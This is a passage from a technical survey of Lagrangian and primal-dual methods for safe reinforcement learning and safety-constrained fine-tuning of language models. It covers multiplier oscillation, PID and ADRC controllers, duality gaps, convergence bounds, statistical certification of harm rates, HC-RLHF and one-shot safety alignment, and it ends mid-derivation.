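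On another task with the same robot and a limit of 50, they varied K_I over several orders of magnitude, with four runs per setting. Without proportional control, a larger K_I made the swings faster and smaller until they disappeared. In the example, when the steps are small, quadrupling the multiplier's step size likewise halves both the length of a cycle and the swing in p that a given error in λ causes. But large values of K_I also reduced the robot's return, because the multiplier jumped between extremes in response to noise. With a proportional gain of 0.25 or 1, the swings were mostly indistinguishable from noise for any K_I above 0.0001, and returns stayed high for K_I below 0.1.

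A duality gap alone can't explain these results. The gap depends on the task, the limit and the policies that the network can represent, and none of these changed when Stooke and colleagues changed the controller. This doesn't prove that the gap was zero, because the problem with the sag has a positive gap and also oscillates until the multiplier is damped.

The policy's step size also matters. *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026) uses a Lagrangian version of SAC, another standard reinforcement learning algorithm, as a baseline. On a Safety Gym navigation task with a limit of 25, raising the policy's learning rate from 0.000005 to 0.0003 made the baseline's return collapse to about zero. The network, task and limit were again the same, so the training dynamics must be responsible. But the collapse may not involve the multiplier, since too high a learning rate can also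 ruin unconstrained training.

Other researchers have had less success with PID control. *Saute RL* reports no significant difference between a PID multiplier and an ordinary one, even after considerable tuning. On a task where a simulated car drives to a goal, the average cost was 13.72 with PID and 16.65 without it. The worst 1% of runs had costs of at least 83 with PID and at least 64 without it, and the returns were the same. None of the Lagrangian algorithms converged on a robot-arm task. These algorithms were baselines for a competing method, but the proportional gain was ten times the integral gain, so the test included real damping.

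In a study with 16 settings, Spoor and colleagues found that PID control exceeded the limit more often than the ordinary update, but this is weaker evidence against PID control. They set both K_P and K_I to 0.0001 and left out the derivative term. Their proportional gain was 2,500 to 10,000 times smaller than those Stooke and colleagues used, so it can't have added much damping.

The gains that work well also vary from task to task. Stooke and colleagues show that multiplying all rewards by ten has the same effect on training as dividing every gain by ten, and they propose rescaling the reward and cost gradients to compensate. According to the documentation of OmniSafe, a widely used toolkit for safe reinforcement learning, a large initial multiplier or learning rate in its Lagrangian methods may lead to low reward, and a small one may lead to broken constraints.

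### Controllers proposed in 2026

*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a controller intended to make the multiplier less dependent on tuning. The controller continually estimates how much noise and policy changes are making the cost drift, and adjusts the multiplier to cancel this drift. It also replaces the fixed limit with a target that starts at the policy's initial cost and falls smoothly to the limit. This prevents the multiplier from rising sharply at the start of training, when the policy is usually far from safe, but allows violations until the target reaches the limit.

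The ordinary update and PID control are both special cases of this rule. On OmniSafe benchmarks, Zhang and colleagues report reductions of up to 74% in the number of violations and up to 89% in their size, though these are best cases rather than averages over tasks. They also derive a minimum gain that ensures stability, but it depends on how strongly the drift responds to the cost and to its rate of change. A designer would have to estimate both responses for the network being trained.

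*Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes some of the instability to the multiplier's objective. For a fixed policy with average cost c and cost limit d, the Lagrangian depends on the multiplier only through λ(d − c), which is linear in λ. The best multiplier is therefore zero if the cost is below the limit and as large as permitted if the cost is above it. This abrupt switch occurs even when the cost estimate is exact. Adding a quadratic regularisation term makes the multiplier vary continuously with the cost. The paper proves convergence for tabular policies with an entropy bonus, where regularisation adds curvature to both the policy's and the multiplier's objectives.

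To enforce a separate limit in every state, researchers have trained a second network that outputs a multiplier for each state. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that this makes the oscillation worse because the network generalises, so an update based on one state also changes the multipliers for others.

### Fixed multipliers against learned ones

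Freezing the multiplier at its best value did not improve results on four navigation tasks, which suggests that the moving multiplier is not the whole problem. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) tested this in the first version of *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, using a cost limit of 25. They trained networks with many fixed multipliers, ten runs each, and took the best value, λ⋆, to be the one at which the average cost crossed the limit. The ordinary learned multiplier did as well as λ⋆ on two tasks and better on the other two.

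The expanded version, with eight tasks and two limits each, chose λ⋆ from 25 values between 0.1 and 10. That takes 250 training runs per task. The fixed multiplier still ended above the limit in 7 of the 16 settings, compared with 4 for the learned one. The results for the four running robots at a limit of 25 show how far it could miss in the other direction:

| Robot | Return, fixed λ⋆ | Return, learned λ | Cost, fixed λ⋆ | Cost, learned λ |
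|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,292 | 1,683 | 6.3 | 24.5 |
| Walker | 2,669 | 3,128 | 3.0 | 22.6 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,862 | 2,746 | 4.8 | 22.3 |
| Ant | −2,602 | 3,387 | 0.5 | 27.8 |

The fixed multiplier left most of the allowance unused, and in three of the four tasks it also produced much less reward. At the looser limit, its main problem was that costs varied widely between runs. The reported spread was 199, 319, 428 and 296 for the four robots, compared with 35, 59, 191 and 163 for the learned multiplier. For HalfCheetah, the fixed multiplier's spread was larger than its average cost of 284.

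Theory predicts this kind of scatter even when the duality gap is zero, because policies with very different costs can tie for the best Lagrangian value at the optimal multiplier. The movement of a learned multiplier causes the oscillation, but it also keeps steering the cost back towards the limit, so damping that movement makes more sense than stopping it.

Spoor and colleagues attribute the learned multiplier's advantage to how it changes during training. It started at 0.001, so the network could learn the task before the penalty became large, while a network with a fixed multiplier faces the full penalty from the first step. This too is an effect of the dynamics, but a positive duality gap could also have contributed, because the results are averages over the last 5% of training. If the policy cycles during that period, its average return can be higher than that of any single feasible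 policy the network can represent. Measuring the return and cost of the final network in each run would help distinguish these explanations.

*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) compares fixed and adaptive multipliers on a network with frozen weights. The network proposes actions and predicts their immediate costs. The system then multiplies each action's probability by exp(−λ × predicted cost) and rescales the results to sum to 1. After each episode, λ rises if the episode exceeded its cost limit and falls if it stayed under. The adaptive multiplier gave a lower average cost than a fixed value chosen from a sweep on the training tasks in four of five environments. In the fifth, the adaptive multiplier gave both a higher cost and a higher return.

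The average multiplier in these tests rose during the early episodes and then declined slowly, with no visible cycle. The policy responds to a new multiplier immediately and through a smooth formula, which avoids much of the delay that makes a trained network overshoot. But a deployment lasted only 10 to 50 episodes, and averaging over deployments can hide swings in individual ones. The comparison also favours the adaptive multiplier, because each deployment had its own randomly drawn cost limit and no single fixed weight can suit them all.

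With the Ant robot, the adaptive multiplier reduced the share of episodes over the limit from 21.0% to 18.4%, compared with no penalty. But the remaining violations were larger, so the average excess per episode rose from 1.56 to 2.23.

### Whether a duality gap makes it worse

Cheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *How Does The Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning Through Diffusion Models?*, attribute the instability of primal-dual methods to the Lagrangian being non-convex. Non-convexity can't be the only cause, because the Lagrangian in the two-response example is linear in each variable and the policy and multiplier still circle.

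Non-convexity can make the oscillations worse, though. In the oscillator description, curvature of the right sign damps the oscillations, and curvature of the wrong sign makes them grow. The problem with the sag has the wrong sign at its constrained optimum and also has a duality gap, but the two don't always occur together. The oscillator's behavior depends on the curvature with respect to the network's weights, which depends on how the weights determine the policy. This curvature can have the wrong sign even if the gap is zero.

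None of these robot experiments measured the duality gap. The most direct evidence comes from Spoor and colleagues, who plotted return against cost for networks trained with different fixed multipliers. For the Hopper, return climbs steeply up to a cost of about 25, more slowly between 25 and 300, and then steeply again. A curve that gets steeper again is not concave, so there could be a duality gap at some cost limits.

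The plot doesn't establish that the network's policies have such a sag. An exact Lagrangian maximiser never lies inside one. Even averaging runs that ended at its two sides would give a point on the straight line between them, which is above the sag. So the networks that produced the Hopper's sag must have stopped short of the best penalised reward, unless the sag comes from noise or curve smoothing.

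## What imperfect optimisation and noisy estimates add

Convergence theorems require bounds on how far each policy falls short of the best penalised reward and on the errors in the cost estimates used to update the multiplier. With accurate cost estimates, the training loop can satisfy the constraint on average even if it optimises its policies poorly, but it can't correct for inaccurate estimates.

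### Four sources of error

A trained policy can fall short for four reasons. The network may be unable to represent the optimal policy. Training may stop before it finds the best policy the network can represent. Return and cost are estimated from finite batches, so the estimates are noisy. Training also uses estimates from other trained networks, which can be wrong. A critic predicts future rewards and costs to guide the policy's updates, and a cost model scores how harmful a response is.

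The amount by which a policy exceeds its limit splits into three parts:

true cost − limit = (true cost − modelled cost) + (modelled cost − measured cost) + (measured cost − limit).

In the two-response example, suppose the cost model gives response A a cost of 0.5 instead of 1, and training stops at p = 0.5. The true cost is then 0.5 and the modelled cost is 0.25. If a batch of 50 responses contains 22 As, the measured cost is 0.22. The policy's true cost exceeds the limit of 0.2 by 0.3, of which 0.25 comes from the cost model, 0.03 from sampling and 0.02 from incomplete optimisation, but the multiplier responds only to the last 0.02.

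A network's limited range of policies mainly reduces the return. It adds to the cost only if the network can't represent any feasible policy.

### Nearly optimal policies at every multiplier

The 2019 convergence theorem of Paternain and colleagues allows each round's policy to be imperfect. It assumes that for every multiplier λ ≥ 0, the reinforcement learning algorithm finds a policy whose Lagrangian value is within a fixed δ of the best the network can achieve.

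Let g_θ be the network's dual function, D_θ its minimum, λ_θ the multiplier that reaches it, and v_k the violation in round k. The policy π_k is within δ of the maximum at λ_k, and its Lagrangian value at λ_θ can't exceed D_θ. Subtracting one inequality from the other gives

g_θ(λ_k) − D_θ ≤ δ − (λ_k − λ_θ) v_k.

The update to the multiplier changes its squared distance from λ_θ by at most 2η(λ_k − λ_θ)v_k + η²v_k². Let B be the largest possible violation in absolute value, and ω any small tolerance. Whenever the dual value exceeds D_θ by more than δ + ηB²/2 + ω, the squared distance shrinks by at least 2ηω. This can happen in at most

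(λ₀ − λ_θ)² / (2ηω)

rounds, so by then some round must have a dual value of at most P⋆ + δ + ηB²/2 + ω. From below, the bound for ε-universal networks keeps the dual value close to P⋆.

The number of rounds can be very large. Suppose γ is 0.99, each step costs between 0 and 1, and the limit on the discounted total is 10, so B is 90. A step size of 0.0001 makes ηB²/2 about 0.4. If the multiplier starts 5 away from its optimum and ω is also 0.4, the theorem allows up to 312,500 rounds, and each round requires a nearly complete reinforcement learning run.

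The theorem also does not bound the policy's cost. Two policies with the same return have Lagrangian values within δ of each other if their costs differ by at most δ/λ. With δ = 0.05 and λ = 0.1, a policy can have an extra cost of 0.5 with no gain in return and still satisfy the assumption.

A mixture of all the policies from training has a stronger guarantee. Imperfect optimisation lowers each policy's Lagrangian value by at most δ, so it lowers the mixture's average return by at most a further δ. To bound the violation, suppose that some policy is below the constraint limit by ξ and that returns span a range W. Once the multiplier exceeds (W + δ)/ξ, any policy within δ of the maximum must satisfy the constraint, so the multiplier falls again. It therefore never exceeds (W + δ)/ξ + ηB, and after K rounds the average violation is at most this cap divided by ηK. Poor optimisation raises the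 cap and slows convergence, but any average violation still shrinks to zero as K grows.

### How plausible is a uniform δ?

Paternain and colleagues justify their assumption by pointing to the good performance of reinforcement learning algorithms. The assumption covers arbitrarily large multipliers, so taken literally it can't hold for most networks. If an algorithm always ends with a cost κ above the lowest achievable cost, its Lagrangian shortfall grows roughly like λκ, and no finite δ covers every λ. If the multiplier is limited to a fixed range and rewards are bounded, some finite δ always exists, but it may be too large to be useful.

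The experiments by Spoor and colleagues give an idea of the size of δ. With the Ant robot and a cost limit of 25, training with the multiplier fixed at λ⋆ gave far less return than training with a learned multiplier. For any λ from 0.1 to 10, the range they searched for λ⋆, the fixed-multiplier policies score at least 5,700 lower than the learned-multiplier policies on return minus λ times cost. The same kind of network could evidently do far better at λ⋆, so δ would have to be at least 5,700, which is more than the robot's whole return.

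The comparison also suggests that the shortfall depends on the order in which training uses the multipliers, since the learned multiplier started near zero. The theorem's assumption must hold only at the multipliers that training visits, which is more plausible than training succeeding at each of them from scratch. Nobody can check even this directly for a large network, because measuring δ requires knowing the best policy.

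### The empirical duality gap

*Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses* (Chamon, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) adds the effect of finite data. It studies supervised learning in which a model minimises one average loss while keeping others below limits, using examples drawn independently from fixed distributions. Training can evaluate the dual problem only on this sample. The empirical duality gap is the difference between the resulting dual value, D̂, and P_θ, the best value that any feasible model achieves on the true distributions.

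If every loss lies between 0 and 1, then with high probability

|P_θ − D̂| ≤ (1 + Δ)(Mν + ζ).

As before, ν is the network's approximation error and M measures how sensitive the losses are to the predictions. The sample term ζ is the largest difference, over all models in the class, between a loss's average on the sample and its average on new data. Δ is the largest sum of optimal multipliers among the true, sampled and unrestricted versions of the problem.

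The sample term shrinks roughly as 1/√N, where N is the number of examples, and grows with the complexity of the model class. One measure of this complexity is the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that the models can label in every possible way. For a VC dimension of 100 and a 5% chance of error, the formula in the paper gives a ζ of about 0.32 with 10,000 examples and 0.04 with a million. Neither is small enough to verify a limit of 1%. Larger networks usually have a higher VC dimension, so reducing ν tends to increase ζ. The sampling error for each constraint also depends on the number of examples it covers. If only 1% of the data are medical questions, a limit on those questions has about ten times the sampling error of a limit on all the data.

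Hard constraints enlarge the gap because they have large multipliers. An error of ζ in a measured cost has the same effect as moving the limit by ζ, which changes the optimal value by about λζ, where λ is the constraint's multiplier. In the factor 1 + Δ, the 1 accounts for the objective's sampling error and Δ accounts for the constraints. Chamon and colleagues prove that Δ is at most 1/ξ, where ξ is the margin by which some model satisfies every constraint. The factor is therefore at most 11 when ξ = 0.1 and at most 101 when ξ = 0.01. Their bound on the constraint violation doesn't depend on the multipliers and is ζ for one of the Lagrangian solutions.

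They also give an example with no slack in the constraints, where more data never helps. The better of two candidate models exactly meets two limits. Sampling error pushes one measured value up whenever it pushes the other down, so the better model always appears to break one of the limits. Enforcing the limits on the sample therefore selects the worse model with probability one, and its loss is twice that of the better model.

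When the solver is imperfect, the paper bounds the error of a model drawn at random from all those produced during training. If each round's Lagrangian value is within ρ of the best, ρ adds to the bound on the loss but not to the bound on the violation, as in the mixture argument above. The final model has a guarantee only for its Lagrangian value. Neither guarantee holds if the algorithm alternates small updates to the model and the multiplier, although the paper reports good results from updating the multiplier once per pass through the data. In one such experiment, which trained an image classifier to resist adversarial changes to its inputs, the multiplier rose above 200 early on and ended below 0.5, so a uniform δ would have to cover that whole range.

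These bounds don't transfer directly to reinforcement learning, where the policy influences which states appear in the data. They come closest to covering single-response fine-tuning on a fixed distribution of prompts, but even there the responses change with the policy.

### What theorems with neural critics cover

A critic's errors can move the policy in the wrong direction, so a convergence theorem has to account for them. *Global Convergence for Average Reward Constrained MDPs with Primal-Dual Actor Critic Algorithm* (Xu, Ganesh and colleagues, 2025) covers critics that are linear in a set of fixed features. *Global Convergence of Average Reward Constrained MDPs with Neural Critic* (Satheesh, Barman and colleagues, 2026) proves the first such result for long-run averages with a multi-layer neural critic and a general class of policies. After T samples, the average loss of return and the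 average constraint violation are both at most of order T^(−1/4), ignoring logarithms, plus errors for what the policy and critic classes can't represent.

Besides Slater's condition and a smooth activation function, Satheesh and colleagues assume that the environment is ergodic, meaning that under every policy the agent can get from any state to any other and isn't locked into a fixed cycle. The environment with home and away isn't ergodic, because an agent that never leaves home never visits the other state. *Regret Analysis of Unichain Average Reward Constrained MDPs* (2026) allows some states to be visited only temporarily and proves average errors of order 1/√T, again up to representation errors. Its condition still excludes the monitoring problem, where one policy can settle permanently in either of two regions.

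The proof also keeps the critic's weights close to their random starting values, where the network's output is almost linear in its weights. This makes the errors easier to bound, but in practice the weights can move much further.

Naskar and Aggarwal (2026), in *Hierarchical Multilevel Monte Carlo for Order-Optimal Neural Actor-Critic in Average-Reward CMDPs*, improve the rate for neural critics to 1/√T. Reducing the part of the error that shrinks with training by a factor of ten then takes about 100 times as many samples, compared with 10,000 times at the earlier rate. Their bound for both the loss of return and the violation has the form

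1/√T + √ε_bias + √ε_app,

up to constants and logarithms. The term ε_app is the critic's mean squared approximation error. The term ε_bias measures how well the policy's available updates can follow the differences in value between actions, in the situations that an optimal policy would meet. Neither shrinks with longer training. If the hidden constant were 1, a mean squared critic error of 0.01 would allow a permanent average violation of 0.1.

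Two of the conditions are hard to meet in practice. The critic's width must grow in proportion to the number of training rounds, so a million rounds would need layers of about a million units. The policy's Fisher information, which measures how strongly its action probabilities respond to its weights, must also stay above a positive constant. In the two-response example, a softmax policy with a single adjustable score has Fisher information p(1 − p), which is about 0.001 when p is 0.001, and a strict safety limit pushes p toward values this small.

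None of this requires the network's own duality gap to be zero. *Learning General Parameterized Policies for Infinite Horizon Average Reward Constrained MDPs* (2024) points out that strong duality, which is central to proofs for tabular policies, doesn't hold for general parametrizations. Naskar and Aggarwal compare the network with the best policy of any kind and use ε_bias to account for what the network can't achieve. Like most earlier results, their theorem is about averages over training.

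### How errors in the cost reach the multiplier

In the bounds proved by Naskar and Aggarwal, the mean squared error of the estimated cost is scaled by the multiplier's step size, but the bias is not. Random errors tend to cancel in the multiplier's running total, while a systematic error accumulates until the policy changes to offset it. If every estimate is 0.05 too low, training brings the measured cost to the limit on average, which leaves the true cost 0.05 above it.

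Their algorithm exploits this difference by accepting more noise in return for less bias. It trains the critic briefly in most rounds and occasionally for much longer, weighting the resulting correction to make up for its rarity. The expected estimate is the same as if every round had used the longest training time, while the average amount of training grows only logarithmically with that time.

Delay is another source of error. A running average over recent batches is less noisy than a single batch, but it includes costs from older policies. In the oscillating version of the two-response example, with both step sizes at 0.1, the distance from the solution grows by 0.5% per round without delay. If each multiplier update uses the cost from five rounds earlier, the distance grows by about 2.5% per round.

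Noise also biases the multiplier upwards when the constraint is slack. Suppose that the best policy leaves an allowance u unused, so the correct multiplier is zero. A batch with an unusually high cost raises the multiplier, but a batch with an unusually low cost can't push it below zero. The errors no longer cancel. If the policy stays fixed and the batch estimates are independent with variance σ², comparing the average squared multiplier before and after an update shows that the long-run average of λ is at most

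η(σ² + u²) / (2u).

For example, suppose that a policy gives harmful responses 15% of the time, the limit is 16%, each batch has 16 responses and the step size η is 0.5. The bound on the average multiplier is then about 0.2, and the actual average is not far below it. A multiplier of this size penalises harmful responses even though the policy already meets the limit, so training sacrifices some reward to make the policy safer than the constraint requires. A smaller step size or larger batches reduce the effect.

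### Certifying a harm rate below 1%

Testing a model after training avoids the problem of noisy multipliers, but it requires enough samples. Suppose a designer wants 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of a model's responses are harmful. If the true rate were 1%, the probability of seeing no harmful response among n independent ones would be 0.99ⁿ. This falls below 5% at n = 299, so about 300 responses without a failure are enough. A test that allows one failure needs 473 responses, and a test that allows two needs 628. Certifying a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 responses without a failure.

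A model can be safe enough and still fail the test. If its true harm rate is 0.5%, the chance of getting through 299 responses without a harmful one is only 22%, and at 0.1% it is 74%. Testing several models creates the opposite risk. If a designer tests ten models that each have a harm rate of exactly 1%, there is a 40% chance that at least one passes.

The calculation assumes that the judge recognises every harmful response. If it misses half of them, 299 responses without a detected failure show only that the true rate of harmful responses is below 2%. More samples would make the estimate of the detected failure rate more precise, but wouldn't show how many failures the judge misses.

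### High-confidence RLHF

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fine-tunes a language model to score well on a reward model trained on human comparisons of responses. Safe RLHF adds a cost model trained on comparisons of harmfulness and uses a multiplier to keep the average cost below a limit. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add a statistical test that the language model must pass before release.

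The procedure, called HC-RLHF, has three steps:

1. Divide the prompts into a training set and a held-out test set.
2. Train a candidate model with a multiplier, using a stricter constraint than the real one. The measured average cost plus a multiple of its standard deviation must stay below the limit.
3. Generate responses to the held-out prompts and calculate an upper confidence bound on the average cost. Release the model if the bound is below the limit, and otherwise report that no solution was found.

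With m test responses, the upper bound is the average cost plus t × (standard deviation)/√m, where t comes from Student's t-distribution and depends on the chosen confidence level. If the bound is valid, the probability of releasing a model whose expected cost exceeds the limit is at most the designer's chosen error rate, such as 10%. The margin in step 2 makes the candidate more likely to pass but does not affect this guarantee.

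The argument doesn't need strong duality, because it doesn't depend on how training produced the candidate. It holds even if the duality gap is large and the multiplier was still oscillating when training stopped. A poor candidate would probably fail the test, so the designer would lose time or helpfulness but would rarely release a model that breaks the limit. The guarantee also applies to a single model, while the convergence theorems mostly cover averages over training.

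Chittepu and colleagues ran the procedure 30 times on a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, with an allowed error rate of 10%. Every candidate passed, and none was unsafe on a larger held-out set. Thirty independent successes would put the failure rate below 9.5% with 95% confidence, just enough to support the 10% claim. But the runs weren't fully independent, because they used resampled versions of the same data.

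HC-RLHF and Safe RLHF were compared on a 3-billion-parameter model at five cost limits, with one run each. Both met limits of 0, −4 and −7, but only HC-RLHF met −9 and −12. GPT-4 then compared their responses to 100 prompts. It judged HC-RLHF more helpful on 55 and Safe RLHF more helpful on 30, with 15 ties. It judged HC-RLHF more harmless on 46 and Safe RLHF more harmless on 29, with 25 ties, but this difference could be due to chance.

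As printed, the algorithm compares the upper bound with 0 even when the designer chooses a stricter limit such as −9. The proof works for nonzero limits only if the algorithm first subtracts the limit from each cost.

The t-test is exact only if the average cost is normally distributed, which can be a poor approximation when harm is rare. If costs are 0 or 1 and fifty responses contain no failures, the average and standard deviation are both zero, so the test's upper bound on the harm rate is also zero. An exact binomial calculation shows only that the rate is below 5.8% at 95% confidence. The paper uses continuous cost scores, which make the problem less extreme, and offers Hoeffding's inequality as an alternative that requires only bounded costs. Hoeffding's inequality is much more cautious. Certifying a harm rate below 1% at 95% confidence requires about 15,000 responses without a failure,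 compared with 299 under the exact calculation. Both the t-test and the Hoeffding test also assume that users will send the same mix of prompts as the test set, as Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge.

More seriously, the procedure defines safety by the learned cost model. If the cost model gives low scores to some kind of harmful response, a candidate can pass while producing many such responses, and a larger test set won't help. The meaning of a zero cost is also uncertain, because HC-RLHF trains its cost model only on which of two responses is more harmful. The training loss therefore depends only on differences between scores. Subtracting 5 from every score leaves the loss unchanged but could turn an average cost of 3 into −2, so that a failing candidate passes. Safe RLHF has extra loss terms that push the scores of harmful responses up and those of harmless ones down, but Chittepu and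 colleagues left these out.

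## How the theory changes for language models with a KL penalty

Fine-tuning usually penalises a language model for moving away from its reference model, the model from which training started. With this KL penalty, the Lagrangian has exactly one maximiser for each multiplier, so maximising it at the optimal multiplier gives the optimal policy. This solves primal recovery for a learner that can assign any probabilities to responses. A network can't represent every such assignment, and the theorems that cover networks still allow large violations of the constraint.

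### One maximiser per multiplier

The penalty is β times the KL divergence,

KL(π‖π_ref) = Eₓ Σ_y π(y | x) log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)),

where x is a prompt, y is a response and Eₓ is the average over prompts. The divergence is zero if the policy matches the reference model and positive otherwise. The designer now wants the highest value of R(π) − β KL(π‖π_ref) among policies with C(π) ≤ d.

A whole response counts as one action, so no action affects later states. Expected reward and cost are therefore linear in the response probabilities, while the KL divergence is strictly convex in them. The penalised objective is then strictly concave, so the constrained problem has only one solution. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) combines this concavity with Slater's condition to prove that the duality gap is zero.

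At a fixed multiplier, the Lagrangian maximiser has an explicit formula:

π_λ(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp((r(x, y) − λc(x, y)) / β) / Z_λ(x).

Each response keeps its probability under the reference model, multiplied by the exponential of its penalised reward over β. The factor Z_λ(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check the formula, take logarithms, which gives r − λc = β log(π_λ/π_ref) + β log Z_λ. Substituting this into the Lagrangian of an arbitrary policy π gives

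L(π, λ) = g(λ) − β KL(π‖π_λ), where g(λ) = λd + β Eₓ log Z_λ(x).

The KL term is zero only if π equals π_λ, so π_λ is the only maximiser and g is the dual function. Minimising g means searching over one number per constraint, however many responses there are. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* uses the same formula to choose a multiplier for decoding time.

If imperfect optimisation leaves a policy's Lagrangian value δ below the maximum, the identity also implies that the policy's KL divergence from π_λ is exactly δ/β. By Pinsker's inequality, the probabilities that the two policies give to any kind of response then differ, on average over prompts, by at most √(δ/(2β)).

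These results don't require a linear constraint. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) uses a second KL divergence to limit how far the mix of perspectives in a model's answers may move from a target mix. Strict concavity and Slater's condition again give a single optimum, which also maximises the penalised objective for some weight. Conversely, the policy that maximises the penalised objective for any positive weight is the constrained optimum when the tolerance is set to the divergence that policy attains. Both results also hold for a limit on average cost. In distribution space, then, some fixed penalty weight always works, unlike in the monitoring problem or the problem with the sag, though the designer still has to find that weight.

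### Two responses and a reference model

Suppose that the reference model in the two-response example gives A and B with equal probability. At multiplier λ, the maximiser gives response A with probability

p = 1 / (1 + exp((λ − 1)/β)).

This equals the permitted 0.2 when exp((λ − 1)/β) is 4, so

λ⋆ = 1 + β log 4 ≈ 1 + 1.386β.

Without the penalty, every p maximises the Lagrangian at λ = 1, but with it, only p = 0.2 does so at λ⋆. The penalised objective at p = 0.2 and the dual function at λ⋆ both equal 0.2 − 0.193β.

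A small β makes the policy very sensitive to errors in the multiplier:

| β | λ⋆ | p if λ is 0.01 too low | p if λ is 0.01 too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.139 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| 0.01 | 1.014 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| 0.001 | 1.001 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

An error of about 1% in the multiplier doubles the rate of harmful responses at β = 0.01, and at β = 0.001 it gives almost the same result as having no penalty.

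The curvature of the dual function measures this sensitivity. At any multiplier λ, it equals the variance of the cost under π_λ, averaged over prompts and divided by β. In the example, it is 0.16/β at the optimum. For costs between 0 and 1, it is at most 0.25/β, which is 2.5 at β = 0.1. As β shrinks, the smooth bend in the dual function approaches the kink it had without the penalty.

Curvature also determines whether the training loop converges. With exact maximisers and a step size of 0.5, the loop alternates forever between always giving A and always giving B if there is no KL penalty. With β = 0.1, the multiplier goes from 0 to 0.40, 0.80 and 1.14, where p is 0.198, and stays there. With β = 0.01, the multiplier keeps jumping, because each round near the solution multiplies its error by 1 − 0.16 × 0.5/0.01 = −7.

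Small gradient steps behave similarly. With both step sizes at 0.1 and no penalty, the distance from the solution grew by a factor of 1.64 in 100 steps. With β = 0.1, it shrank to about 7% of its starting value, but with β = 0.01, it still grew by a factor of about 1.2. The penalty guarantees a unique solution for any positive β, but guarantees convergence only if β is large enough for the step sizes.

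Whether β is large depends on the scale of the rewards and costs. Multiplying them all by ten has the same effect on the maximiser as dividing β by ten. A β of 0.1 is a strong penalty if rewards range from 0 to 1, but a very weak one if they range over 50 points.

### Finding the multiplier before training

Most constrained fine-tuning still alternates between the policy and the multiplier, as *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* notes. Each change to the multiplier then requires more training of a large network. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, avoid this by using the explicit dual function to find the multiplier in advance. Their method has three steps:

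1. Sample many responses to each prompt from the reference model, and score each response for reward and safety.
2. Estimate the dual function from these scores and find the multiplier that minimises it.
3. Fine-tune the model once, with the multiplier fixed at that value.

Step 2 involves no training. The same samples can be reused for every multiplier, cost limit and β, because changing any of these only changes each response's weight in the estimate. With several constraints, the optimal multipliers are unique unless some weighted combination of the safety scores depends only on the prompt.

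Huang and colleagues require the trained model's average safety score to exceed the reference model's by at least a margin b. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change this constraint, even if the constant differs from prompt to prompt, so the arbitrary zero point that was a problem for HC-RLHF's cost model doesn't matter here. The scale of the scores still matters, though. A model can also improve by the required margin and remain harmful if the reference model was harmful enough.

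Step 3 uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which replaces reinforcement learning with supervised training on pairs of responses. One response in each pair is randomly labelled as preferred, with a higher probability for the one with the higher penalised reward. The network then learns to predict these labels from the ratio of each response's probability under the network to its probability under the reference model. With unlimited data and a network that could represent every policy, the result would be π_λ.

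Their experiments used the language model Alpaca-7B and the reward and cost models from Safe RLHF. They sampled 128 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and set β to 0.1. They predicted safety improvements between −1.42 and 5.39 for eight multipliers between 0.1 and 2, and trained one model with each multiplier. Six of the eight predictions fell within the 95% confidence interval of the measured improvement. The other two models were slightly safer than predicted. Training took about 15 hours per model on a single GPU.

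The predicted safety improvement is also not very sensitive to the multiplier. It rises by at most 7.4 points per unit of λ between neighbouring settings, so an error of 0.01 in λ would change it by less than 0.1 points. This is reassuring because a β of 0.1 is tiny compared with safety scores that span tens of points, so the policy could have been much more sensitive. Averaging over prompts probably explains why it isn't. The policy may switch abruptly from one response to another on each prompt, but it does so at different multipliers for different prompts.

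The small β also makes the dual function hard to estimate. A response whose penalised reward is 1 point higher than another's gets e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times the weight in the estimate. The estimate for each prompt therefore depends almost entirely on the best of its 128 responses, but the exact π_λ may give high probability to responses too rare to appear in a sample of that size. The agreement between prediction and training is useful evidence for the method, but it doesn't test the exact formula.

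This also explains a bias that Huang and colleagues report. With fewer than about 100 responses per prompt, the estimated multiplier tends to be too large, especially for strict margins. A small sample contains fewer very safe responses, so reaching the same margin takes a higher multiplier. They found that the number of responses per prompt matters more than the number of prompts, since the multiplier stabilised at about 600 prompts.

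The curvature bound in their theory should be G²/β rather than the printed G/β, where G is the largest size of a safety score, because a variance scales with the square of the score. For scores of 20 or more the difference is large, and a step size based on the printed bound could be far too big.

Errors in the safety model pass through to the result. Let ε be the root-mean-square error in the difference between the safety scores of two reference responses. Huang and colleagues prove that the true margin falls short of b by at most

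(ε/√2) × (1 + √χ),

where χ is the average of (π/π_ref)² over the reference model's responses. If the policy matches the reference model, χ is 1. If it always gives a response that the reference model gives once in 10,000 times, χ is 10,000 and the bound is about 71ε. An error that looks negligible on the reference model's responses can thus matter a great deal after training, and a weak KL penalty makes this more likely.

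### From response probabilities to network weights

The one-shot method computes the multiplier for a learner that can adopt any response probabilities, but step 3 trains a network. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment of Large Language Models with Constrained Learning*, bound the error this introduces. They assume that for every policy π there is a setting of the weights whose policy π_θ is close to π in two ways:

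- For every prompt, the absolute differences between the two sets of response probabilities add up to at most ν.
- For every prompt, the two policies' KL divergences from the reference model differ by at most ν.

Let M be the largest absolute value of the reward or of the constraint score, which is the safety score measured from its required level. Replacing π_λ by its closest imitation lowers the Lagrangian by at most

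δ = (M + β + Mλ)ν.

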